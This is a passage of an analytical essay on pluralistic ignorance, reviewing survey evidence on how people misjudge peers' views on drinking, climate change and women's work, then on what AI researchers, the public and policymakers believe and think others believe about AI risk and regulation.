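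Neither finding rules out pluralistic ignorance, since the Princeton students were also judging their own group and still got it wrong.

### Climate change

The largest body of evidence on a disputed danger concerns climate change. Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans about policies such as a carbon tax and a move to fully renewable electricity. Between 66% and 80% supported the major policies or expressed concern about the climate, but the average estimates of those figures were only 37% to 43%. Estimates were at least 20 percentage points too low on average in every state and demographic group the researchers examined.

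Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) found the same thing almost everywhere. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income to fight climate change, but people thought that only 43% of others would. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used the same data to test whether AI models could predict this gap in each country. The gap averaged 29 points when every country counted equally, and ranged from 44 points in Guinea and 42 in Afghanistan to about 12 in Thailand and France.

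In both surveys, most people held a view they thought only a minority shared, which makes these the clearest large examples of pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. They also show that pluralistic ignorance can exist even when people discuss a subject openly. Governments, newspapers and schoolchildren have talked about climate change for decades, and pollsters regularly publish how many people are worried, but publishing the information evidently doesn't make it common knowledge.

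The 69% may be too high, however, because people can tell an interviewer that they would give away 1% of their income without having to do it. If many of them would back out when asked to pay, 43% might be a reasonable guess about what others would really do. Bursztyn and Yang note more generally that when people want to look good, their answers about others may be more honest than their answers about themselves. They report that researchers have checked for this in some studies and found little sign of it, but that it did matter for questions about social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

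Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim argued in *Climate of Silence* (2016) that people who worry about the climate seldom bring it up because they wrongly think others don't share their concern. Their silence then makes concern look even rarer, a process known as the spiral of silence. But cause and effect are hard to separate in a survey taken at one moment. Silence could also cause the misperception, since people who never talk about the climate, perhaps because they find it dull or depressing, never find out what their friends think.

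### Guesses that drift toward the middle

Part of the gap may have nothing to do with silence or social pressure. When people are unsure of a percentage, many of them say something near 50%. Suppose 60% of respondents know the true figure and the other 40% have no idea and answer 50%. If the true figure is t, the average guess is

0.6t + 0.4 × 50 = 0.6t + 20

which gives these results:

| True share who hold a view | Average guess | Error |
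|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | −16 |
| 80% | 68% | −12 |
| 69% | 61% | −8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 32% | +12 |

Everyone in this example feels free to say what they think, yet a survey would find that people underestimate how many others hold each majority view and overestimate how many hold each minority view. A researcher who asked only about majority views might conclude that many people were hiding their support for them.

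Counting how many people guess too low is no better, because when support is high, even random guesses will mostly be too low. In a Saudi survey described below, 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home, and 92% of the men underestimated that support. Someone who picked a number at random between 0 and 100 would guess too low 82% of the time.

The drift can bring an average guess closer to 50% but never past it. Even if every respondent in the 125 countries had answered 50%, the average would not have fallen to 43%, as it did. At least 7 of the 26 points must therefore have another cause, and 18 must if the drift is as strong as the table assumes. For the same reason, the drift can't fully explain the American guesses of 37% to 43%. It might explain the gaps in Thailand and France, since it can produce an error of 12 points by itself. It can't explain the error in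 the Princeton ratings, because students guessed further from the middle of the scale than the truth was.

Bursztyn and Yang looked for the drift across their whole collection. They found no sign that people did best when the truth was near the midpoint, as would be expected if the drift were the main source of error. The lopsidedness of the errors also didn't depend much on where the truth lay. These results are reassuring, but the test is coarse. It compares beliefs about income, immigration, voting and vaccination, which differ in many other ways, and those differences could easily hide a moderate drift.

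People's guesses may also shift toward a number other than 50%. If people assume that about 30% of the public will pay for any good cause, and adjust only a third of the way from there to the truth, they will guess 43% when the truth is 69%. This matches the climate survey, even without social pressure.

A study can rule these explanations out, but it has to ask some extra questions:

1. **Ask half the respondents the question in reverse**, such as how many people would *not* give 1% of their income. If people really believe that 43% would give, the answer should be about 57%. If they are drifting toward 30%, it will be about 30%, and the two answers will add up to only 73%. One study in Bursztyn and Yang's review did something similar by asking about both highly educated and poorly educated immigrants. People underestimated immigrants' education either way.
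2. **Ask about something equally common that nobody would hide**, such as having eaten breakfast that morning. If people underestimate breakfast as badly as they underestimate concern about the climate, the error is probably about percentages. Asking about an unpopular view as well would show whether people overestimate it by a similar amount.
3. **Ask how sure people are.** Drift comes from uncertainty, so it should be weak among confident respondents. In the few studies that asked, including the Saudi one, confident people did guess more accurately.

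Paying people for correct guesses is a common precaution, but in the review it made no systematic difference to accuracy. The first two questions would be especially useful in surveys about AI, where people may have very little idea what others think.

### Telling people the truth

If misjudging others keeps people from acting, correcting the mistake should change what they do. Schroeder and Prentice tested this on 452 new Princeton students, who met in their residential groups. Each group watched a seven-minute video of social scenes with alcohol and then talked for twenty minutes. Some groups learned that students overestimate one another's comfort with drinking, and discussed why. The others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol.

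Four to six months later, students from the first kind of discussion reported 3.10 drinks a week, and those from the second kind reported 5.05. This is a large effect for twenty minutes of talk, and there are reasons to doubt it:

- Only 143 of the 452 students took part in the follow-up, which ended early when the student newspaper wrote about the project.
- The result was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the analysis treated students as independent of one another even though they lived and talked in groups.
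- No group went without a discussion, so the talk about responsible decisions may have increased drinking. Women who had that talk reported 4.0 drinks a week, compared with 3.0 for women in a campus survey in 1992.

By the follow-up, the gap between students' own comfort and their estimate of the average student's had shrunk from 0.78 points to 0.25, but it had shrunk equally after both kinds of discussion. Schroeder and Prentice concluded that learning about pluralistic ignorance worked by weakening the pressure to conform, not by changing students' idea of what the average student thought. If so, it may have mattered that the students heard the news together, as Ana and Ben heard the poll result from their manager. Later campaigns to correct students' beliefs about drinking have had mixed results at best, and some evaluations didn't measure whether those beliefs had become more accurate.

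The strongest evidence that a correction can change behavior comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands have traditionally had the final say on whether their wives work. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott told some married men how many of their peers supported women working outside the home. These men were more likely than men who weren't told to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home. In a separate experiment, women who learned how many men approved were more likely to choose a temporary job outside the home over one they could do from home.

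Drift toward 50% may have contributed to the men's mistake, but it can't explain why correcting the mistake changed what they did. The result doesn't show why they changed. Some may have stopped worrying about their neighbors' disapproval, as the permission view holds. Others may have been unsure whether it was a good idea for their wives to work, and taken the news that most men like them thought so as evidence that it was.

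Correcting misperceptions of public opinion on climate change has had much less effect. Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied 3,653 adults in 11 countries, who underestimated how many people accept that humans cause climate change. Telling them the real figure had little effect on most outcomes, though it made them slightly more willing to express their views. Powdthavee and Geiger describe the wider evidence on corrections as mixed, and say corrections tend to work best where the misperception is large.

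The Saudi trial is also unusual because its effects lasted for months. To compare experiments, Bursztyn and Yang calculated what percentage of the people who weren't already doing something began to do it because of the new information. If a correction raises the number who sign up from 20 people in 100 to 28, for example, it has persuaded 8 of the other 80, or 10%. The figure exceeded 10% in about a third of the studies, but the great majority of those measured behavior immediately, in the same survey. Many of the studies that waited found effects close to zero, although they were also more likely to be about politics.

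People's beliefs changed more easily than their behavior. In about 40% of the studies, the information moved beliefs at least halfway to the truth. People may later have forgotten what they learned, or found another reason to go on as before. Bursztyn and Yang give the example of someone who learns that immigrants commit less crime than they thought, then opposes immigration because of jobs instead.

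One plausible reason a correction would do more for Saudi wives than for the climate is that a wife's family benefits whatever anyone else does. A husband who stops fearing gossip can help her find a job. Someone who learns that most people would pay to protect the climate still can't protect it alone, and may not know where to send the money. They might even leave the matter to others, as some of the Hong Kong students may have done. If this is right, a correction works when fear of disapproval was the main obstacle. That fear might be the main thing keeping a worried AI researcher from speaking up at lunch, but it's probably not the main obstacle to stopping a project.

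The climate trials are also a weak test of what an alarm could do. Each person read the true figure alone, while everyone around them went on believing the wrong one. The five colleagues knew more about each other after the anonymous poll, because each at least knew that the others had been sent the same email. A better trial would give the true figure to some communities privately, announce it publicly in others and withhold it from the rest, then record who speaks and who acts over several months. It would also ask people again how serious they think the danger is, because if their concern had risen too, the announcement might have worked as evidence of the danger.

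## What AI researchers believe and what they think colleagues believe

Very few surveys have asked AI researchers to guess one another's views on AI, although many have asked people to guess their peers' views on drinking or climate change. The best survey of AI researchers' guesses is from 2022.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then predicted what percentage of active NLP researchers would agree. The results cover 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues.

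| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent advances are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
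| Scaling up existing techniques could solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

This is weak support for the idea that researchers' concern about AI is hidden. The catastrophe question comes closest to the kind of worry Yudkowsky had in mind, and respondents' average prediction of their colleagues' views was almost exactly right. People who found a catastrophe plausible were a minority, so they would have learned from the true figure that nearly two-thirds of their colleagues disagreed. The majority who thought AGI should be a priority seem to have known that they were a majority. Respondents underestimated how many colleagues expected revolutionary change, by 16 points, but they still guessed that most did.

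The survey could detect hidden dissent, because it found some on another subject. Two-thirds of respondents thought that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, but the average guess was that just under half would think so. This is pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, about an opinion that a researcher might well keep from colleagues who publish the research. In a longer report on the survey, Michael and colleagues (2022) suggest that critics may be less likely to speak up in public, or that people hear them but think they are unusual.

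The largest errors were about scaling and about other sciences. Much of the field was talking about ever-larger language models in 2022, and respondents seem to have overestimated how much their colleagues believed in them. They also underestimated one another's optimism. On average, they guessed that 71% of their colleagues thought NLP would do more good than harm in future, when 87% did, but the tendency of guesses to fall closer to 50% could explain that whole gap.

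### What an average can hide

A group's average guess can be right even when most of its members are wrong. On whether governments should regulate NLP, 41% agreed and the average prediction was fairly close at 35%, but 31% of respondents predicted less than 20%. Across the whole survey, respondents who were "slightly confident" in their predictions did best, and they still missed by 18.5 percentage points on average. Those who were completely confident missed by 20.9.

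The permission view depends on what worried people in particular believe about their colleagues. Suppose the 36% who found a catastrophe plausible had guessed 25%, and everyone else had guessed 44%. The average guess would still have been 37%, but the worried respondents would have underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them. The average can't rule this out, though the false consensus effect makes it unlikely, since worried people usually guess higher than calm ones.

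The close match is also partly luck. Respondents chose a range, such as 20–40%, and Michael and colleagues counted each choice as its midpoint, so a respondent who knew the true figure was 36% would have been counted as guessing 30%. The two questions that mention AGI were also easy, because someone who had no idea and guessed 50% would have been nearly right.

Field-wide figures may not describe any particular group within the field. Among respondents who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP, 53% found a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. The survey doesn't show whether they knew that most of their group shared this concern, because respondents predicted only the views of the field as a whole. Only 22% of respondents worked in industry, so the survey shows little about the companies that build the most advanced systems. It also predates ChatGPT, and researchers'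 opinions of AI and their guesses about each other's opinions may have changed a great deal since.

Michael and colleagues wrote that NLP researchers already knew AGI was controversial, but that with the survey "we can know that we know that it's controversial." This is the step from mutual knowledge toward common knowledge. According to the weaker version of the permission view, the survey could have led more people to speak even though their guesses were already accurate. Researchers did begin talking much more openly about AI risk in the following year, but ChatGPT is a more obvious reason than a survey of 327 people.

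### When colleagues seem more alarmed than they are

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) found an error in the opposite direction among about 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work at AE Studio, a company that does some of this research itself. Respondents rated a series of statements twice, once for what they thought and once for what they thought the alignment community believed.

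Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues generally did. They also predicted that the community would see alignment research and work on more capable AI as incompatible, although most respondents thought the two were compatible. They were much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising.

If people who expected AGI later were keeping quiet because everyone else seemed to expect it soon, the situation was the reverse of Yudkowsky's conference panel. Publicly announcing everyone's views would then have made the group less alarmed, though still worried, since roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

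The mismatch could also have more mundane explanations. People who think AGI is close have more reason to write about it, so their colleagues hear from them more often. Berg and colleagues also recruited almost everyone through the online forum LessWrong, but asked them to guess what "the community as a whole" believed. If researchers who don't answer surveys on LessWrong expected AGI sooner, the guesses could have been right about the community and the respondents unusual.

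People can work closely together on AI risk without knowing how worried the others are. Grace is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of AI. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she says that she doesn't know all her colleagues' beliefs about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

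### From 3% to 78%

Before asking whether researchers hide their concern, it helps to know how much concern there is. Surveys seem to disagree wildly about this.

The highest figures come from two surveys that asked directly about catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI better than humans at every task would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

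The lowest figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study of 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Only 3% of those who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. Malicious use, other misuse, misinformation and jobs were all named more often. When asked to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater.

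| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% |
| Grace and colleagues | At least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 58% |
| Grace and colleagues | At least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | 38–51% |
| Field | People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% |
| Michael and colleagues | A nuclear-scale catastrophe is plausible | 36% |
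| O'Donovan and colleagues | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Existential risk is the one thing that worries them most | 3% |

One person could easily give most of these answers. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will lead to human extinction, but see fake videos misleading voters today. She would be among the 58% in the AI Impacts survey, and would tell the London researchers that misinformation worries her most. She would probably agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. If she keeps reading predictions of near-certain doom, she might also say that people overstate the risk. She might still expect AI to do more good than harm. At least a fifth of Field's respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate them.

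The London question is a particularly poor measure of how many people worry about extinction, because each person could name only one main worry. Few homeowners would probably say that fire is their main worry about their house, but most have insurance.

The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They used separate categories for worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most about 12%, since some answers may have fallen into more than one category. AI Impacts, by contrast, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which combines two worries that the London survey separated. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*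 that the 3% leaves out a larger group who worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. She still thinks such fears are a small part of researchers' worries, and even a total of 12% supports that view.

The AI Impacts figures also have problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American that many questions were written from the point of view of people who already feared extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that junior researchers were more likely to respond. That may be true, but Grace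 and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was.

The exact percentages look unreliable. Among respondents asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, 47% gave it at least a 10% chance. In a different group, asked only about cases where humans fail to control AI, 51% did, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but people who had thought hard about the probabilities would probably have given the narrower event a clearly lower number.

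### Worried enough to act?

The permission view holds only if some people would act on the danger if it were socially safe to do so. None of these surveys measures whether they would. The surveys suggest that many researchers think an AI catastrophe is possible, but few think about it more than other harms or believe AI will do more harm than good.

People can therefore disagree about what a typical researcher's 5% means. Someone who smelled smoke and put the chance of a fire at 5% would surely get up and look, so a defender of the permission view can reasonably ask why so many researchers carry on as normal. Embarrassment may stop them, or they may not believe the number in a way that affects what they do. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully, and people may say 5% when they mean "probably not, but I can't rule it out." Researchers may also think there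 is nothing useful they can do. In the AI Impacts survey, 54% called a standard argument about the danger of misaligned AI "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field", but respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

In 2023, 70% of respondents said that society should give AI safety research higher priority than it did, up from 49% in 2016. But only 35% chose a slower pace when asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose a faster one. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differ, so comparing the two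 surveys can't show how large any shift was.

Answers to one AI Impacts survey question suggest that researchers may face a social penalty for seeming worried about AI. AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". They may have been thinking of the general public. But a young researcher who knows that most colleagues feel this way has a good reason not to sound concerned, since she could seem not to understand her own field. She might keep quiet even if she judges her colleagues' views correctly. In that case, announcing how many of them privately gave extinction a 5% chance might help her, but only if it also changed what they thought of people who say so aloud.

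### The survey nobody seems to have run

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI researchers, or staff at AI companies, how worried they think their colleagues are. The nearest thing from AI Impacts is its *Metasurvey*, an informal game that invited readers to guess the median answers to one of its surveys. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. This is relevant to the permission view, but people can fear for their reputations whether or not they are right about what their colleagues think.

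A useful survey would go to the staff of the leading AI companies and include at least these questions:

1. **Should the company delay its next major model until outside experts have tested it for dangerous abilities?** A specific proposal is better than a question about "concern", because people who agree with it want something to change.
2. **What percentage of your team would say yes, and what percentage of the whole company?** People may know their team well and still misjudge everyone else. They should give an exact number, not a range.
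3. **What do you think your colleagues would guess?** If most people support a delay and know that others do too, but think their colleagues don't know it, a public announcement could still matter.
4. **How many colleagues would have to support a delay openly before you did, and why?** The reasons people give would help to show whether they fear looking foolish or doubt their own judgment.

The survey would also need checks for careless guessing, which the climate surveys lacked. For example, it could ask half the staff how many colleagues would say no.

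The most important number would be the average guess among people who support a delay. Here is how to read some possible results:

| Staff who support a delay | Supporters' average guess | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 30% | Support is hidden, as the permission view needs |
| 65% | 60% | People know they have company, so something else keeps them quiet, or they lack only common knowledge |
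| 20% | 20% | There is little hidden support to reveal |
| 20% | 45% | Supporters overestimate their numbers, and the truth would discourage them |

The biggest practical problem is low response rates. Only about 5% of the researchers the London team invited completed its survey. This is especially harmful here because a low response rate can create the appearance of pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 30% of a company's staff support a delay, and everyone guesses that figure correctly. If supporters are twice as likely to answer the survey, they will make up 46% of the respondents, and everyone's correct guess will look 16 points too low.

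Something like this may have happened in the NLP survey. Respondents underestimated by more than 15 percentage points the share of their colleagues who thought private firms had too much influence over the field. But nearly three-quarters of the respondents were academics, and 82% of academics held this view, compared with 58% of people in industry. Michael and colleagues point out that the underestimate may partly reflect the high proportion of academics in the sample.

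It would therefore be better to get answers from nearly everyone in a few teams than from a small fraction of a whole company. A random sample of a hundred supporters would be enough to estimate their average guess to within about 5 points, if their guesses had a standard deviation of 25 points. It would be harder to convince employees that their managers would never see their individual answers. An outside organization would probably have to run the survey, and the company would have to agree beforehand to publish the results.

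## What the public and policymakers think others believe about AI

AI researchers are hard to survey well, but pollsters surveyed Americans about AI throughout 2026 and repeatedly found more of them worried than hopeful.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March. 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, and 17% expected a positive one. About 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while only 8% of respondents thought it had done too much. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

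The wording of a question changes how many Americans say they are worried about AI, but the worried still seem to outnumber the positive. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that used random samples. When the Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio of the last two groups was more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

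### Worry about AI and worry about catastrophe

Someone who expects to lose a job to AI would count as worried in all of these polls, even if they had never thought about human extinction. Polls that ask directly about catastrophe still find a lot of concern. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could.

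These questions set a low bar, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something that could happen and then give it little thought. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. Pew asked people to describe the main risks in their own words. They mostly wrote about AI weakening human abilities and relationships, though a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to a 2025 podcast interview by Robert Wiblin with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society. Similarly, many AI researchers granted some chance of extinction, but very few named it as their main worry.

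Many members of the public are worried, as the permission view requires, but they don't seem to be hiding it. Quinnipiac polls by telephone, so the 73% of respondents who said AI might threaten human survival said so aloud to a stranger. Admitting this to a stranger is easier than admitting it to a boss, but it would be surprising for so many people to do so if the subject were deeply embarrassing.

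Fear of an AI catastrophe may be becoming partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in 2026. Conservatives who worry about extinction might now have a new reason to keep quiet, because the worry sounds liberal.

### Is it enthusiasm that people don't see?

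No published poll appears to have asked people how many others worry about AI, or how many want the government to regulate it. The closest research, *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, examines positive attitudes instead, using an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments on another 761. People consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it themselves. The effects were medium-sized.

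In this study, people underestimated their neighbors' enthusiasm for AI. If they were failing to see one another's worry, we might expect them to overestimate that enthusiasm instead. The result therefore seems to be evidence against hidden concern, but there are two reasons not to give it much weight.

People can like AI and fear it at the same time. In the Annenberg survey, 67% of respondents had used AI at least a few times in the past month, and 57% expected it to be good for medical research. Even among the few who thought AI's overall impact would be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate it. A person could therefore underestimate both how many neighbors enjoy using chatbots and how many want stricter rules for the companies that make them.

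The other is the drift of unsure guesses toward the middle of the scale, as in the climate surveys. If most participants felt positive about AI, drift alone would make them underestimate one another's enthusiasm. It would also make Americans underestimate how many people want more regulation. If the true figure were 65%, as much drift as in the earlier climate example would lower the average guess to 59%. An average guess of 59% would therefore not be a sign of hidden concern, but a guess of 40% would be.

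In the study, the link between what people thought of others' attitudes and their own willingness to use AI was partly explained by how risky they thought AI was, and partly by whether they expected it to be useful to them. People who believed that others disliked AI seem to have taken this as a sign of danger, as the evidence view predicts. This kind of analysis can't firmly establish causes, since someone who already thinks AI is risky may also assume that others agree. Still, the result suggests that correcting people's beliefs about one another can also change their estimate of the danger, and in this case the correction would make them calmer.

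Two other surveys come close to asking about second-order beliefs:

- Pew asked whether people made AI out to be a bigger or smaller deal than it really is. Yam told Wiblin that 36% said smaller, 36% said about right and 21% said bigger. The 36% may feel that others aren't taking AI seriously enough, but some of them were probably thinking of its benefits.
- King's College London found that 60% of people in Britain thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, while 27% thought it had harmed their own. People evidently believe that AI is worse for others than for themselves, but this says nothing about how worried they think others are.

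People who work in AI may misjudge the public more than the public misjudges itself. Wiblin said that he and almost everyone he talks to about AI were "completely out of touch" with how ordinary Americans feel about it. Pew found a gap in estimates of how often people interact with AI, rather than how they feel about it. Nearly 80% of the AI experts it surveyed thought that people in the US interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said they did. The experts could be right, because, as Yam pointed out, people don't always know when they are interacting with AI.

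### How politicians misread voters

An elected official who is worried about AI has to guess what both voters and colleagues think, and politicians are often bad at this. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, analyzed 3,765 American politicians' perceptions of their constituents' opinions on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state-level politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans made the largest errors. The pattern held across districts and states, so it is unlikely to come from guesses drifting toward 50%. Where most people support a conservative policy, such drift would lead politicians to underestimate that support.

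Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, found similar errors among senior congressional staff, who often tell members of Congress what voters want. They asked the staff about gun control, limits on carbon pollution, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and the minimum wage.

Researchers have offered several explanations:

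- **Who gets in touch.** Broockman and Skovron noted that Republican citizens had recently been especially likely to contact legislators, particularly Republican ones. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2024) later found no support for this explanation.
- **Which groups supply information.** Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups had a more distorted picture of their constituents, according to Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues.
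- **Their own opinions.** The same study found that staff tended to assume that constituents agreed with them, which is the false consensus effect again.
- **The question itself.** Canadian municipal politicians overestimated their constituents' conservatism only half as much when they spread twenty tokens along a left-right scale to represent residents, instead of placing the average resident on it. Some of the error may therefore come from asking busy people for a single number.

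These explanations don't have clear implications for AI. If staff hear more from AI companies than from worried voters, they may underestimate support for regulation. But an official who personally wants regulation will tend to assume that voters want it too. The general bias toward thinking voters are conservative doesn't help much, because most Republicans support regulating AI. Nobody appears to have asked officials what share of their constituents worry about AI, so any claim that they underestimate it is an inference from findings about guns, carbon and the minimum wage.

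If officials do misjudge public opinion, accurate figures might change how they vote. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the legislature, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions. The result supports the idea that second-order beliefs matter in politics. The legislators didn't need a public announcement, because each was trying to predict voters, not one another.

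In a later attempt, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) invited 2,346 American legislators to look at an online summary of opinion in their districts. Only 11% did so, and they were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards. New Mexico's legislators had probably heard little from voters about special-session spending, so they learned something new from the survey, whereas most politicians think they already know where voters stand on familiar issues.

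AI could resemble either case. There are many national polls about AI but few local ones. AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents average about five for each of the 435 House districts. A member of Congress can therefore accept that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and still believe that their own district, which may be hoping for a data center, is different.

### What officials themselves think

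Surveys of officials' own views at least show whether they have any concern to hide. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT came out. Each round had just over 500 respondents.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated: all officials | 56% | 74% |
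| AI should be regulated: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI should be regulated: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The shift probably happened because many of these officials changed their minds or thought about the subject for the first time, rather than because ChatGPT's very public release acted as an alarm that gave them permission to speak. They were answering a researcher's questionnaire, where a worried official had little reason to pretend to be calm in 2022. The comparison can't establish that ChatGPT was the cause, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other things happened that year.

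The same survey gives two reasons why an official who favors regulation might do nothing about it. Across its two rounds, 57% of respondents thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% didn't feel informed enough to make them. Neither reason is a fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues, although people who feel ignorant about a subject may well avoid raising it. Similarly, in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23% of British members of Parliament felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, though 44% felt optimistic about it.

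HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports a survey in which 57% of Democratic and 57.5% of Republican congressional aides wanted a mixture of federal and state rules on AI, while President Trump was trying to exclude most state rules. Republican aides who disagree with a Republican president have an obvious reason to keep quiet, and each may not know how many others share their opinion. They would be a good group in which to look for pluralistic ignorance, but the survey measured only what the aides themselves wanted.

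### Known, but how important?

Voters' worry about AI may already be close to common knowledge among officials, since polls on it are often in the news, and politicians follow polls and know that other politicians do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described officials from Trump down to township supervisors as already navigating public opinion on AI in May 2026. This worry is less likely to be common knowledge among the public, since most people don't read polls, and decades of published polls on climate change haven't stopped Americans from underestimating one another's concern.

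Officials who know the poll results can still disagree about what they mean. In 2025 an Ipsos poll found that 42% of Americans said AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 41% said the reverse, while Pew found 50% concerned and 10% excited. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, in the newsletter secondraven, argues that such answers depend on what people take "AI" to mean. Some polls are also unreliable. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the question, 3% agreed.

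Polls are even less clear about what voters want officials to do, and a senator who supports a pause and one who opposes it can both quote a recent poll. In the Politico poll that Landymore describes, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

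Officials may also think that voters are worried about AI but won't base their vote on it. Suppose that 65% of a district wants more regulation and 8% wants less, as in the Annenberg survey. If 4% of the first group would switch their vote over AI, they make up 2.6% of the district. If 40% of the second group would switch, perhaps because it includes people whose jobs or investments depend on AI, they make up 3.2%. A legislator who knew all of this would still lose more votes than they gained by supporting a popular law. None of the polls measures how many people would switch.

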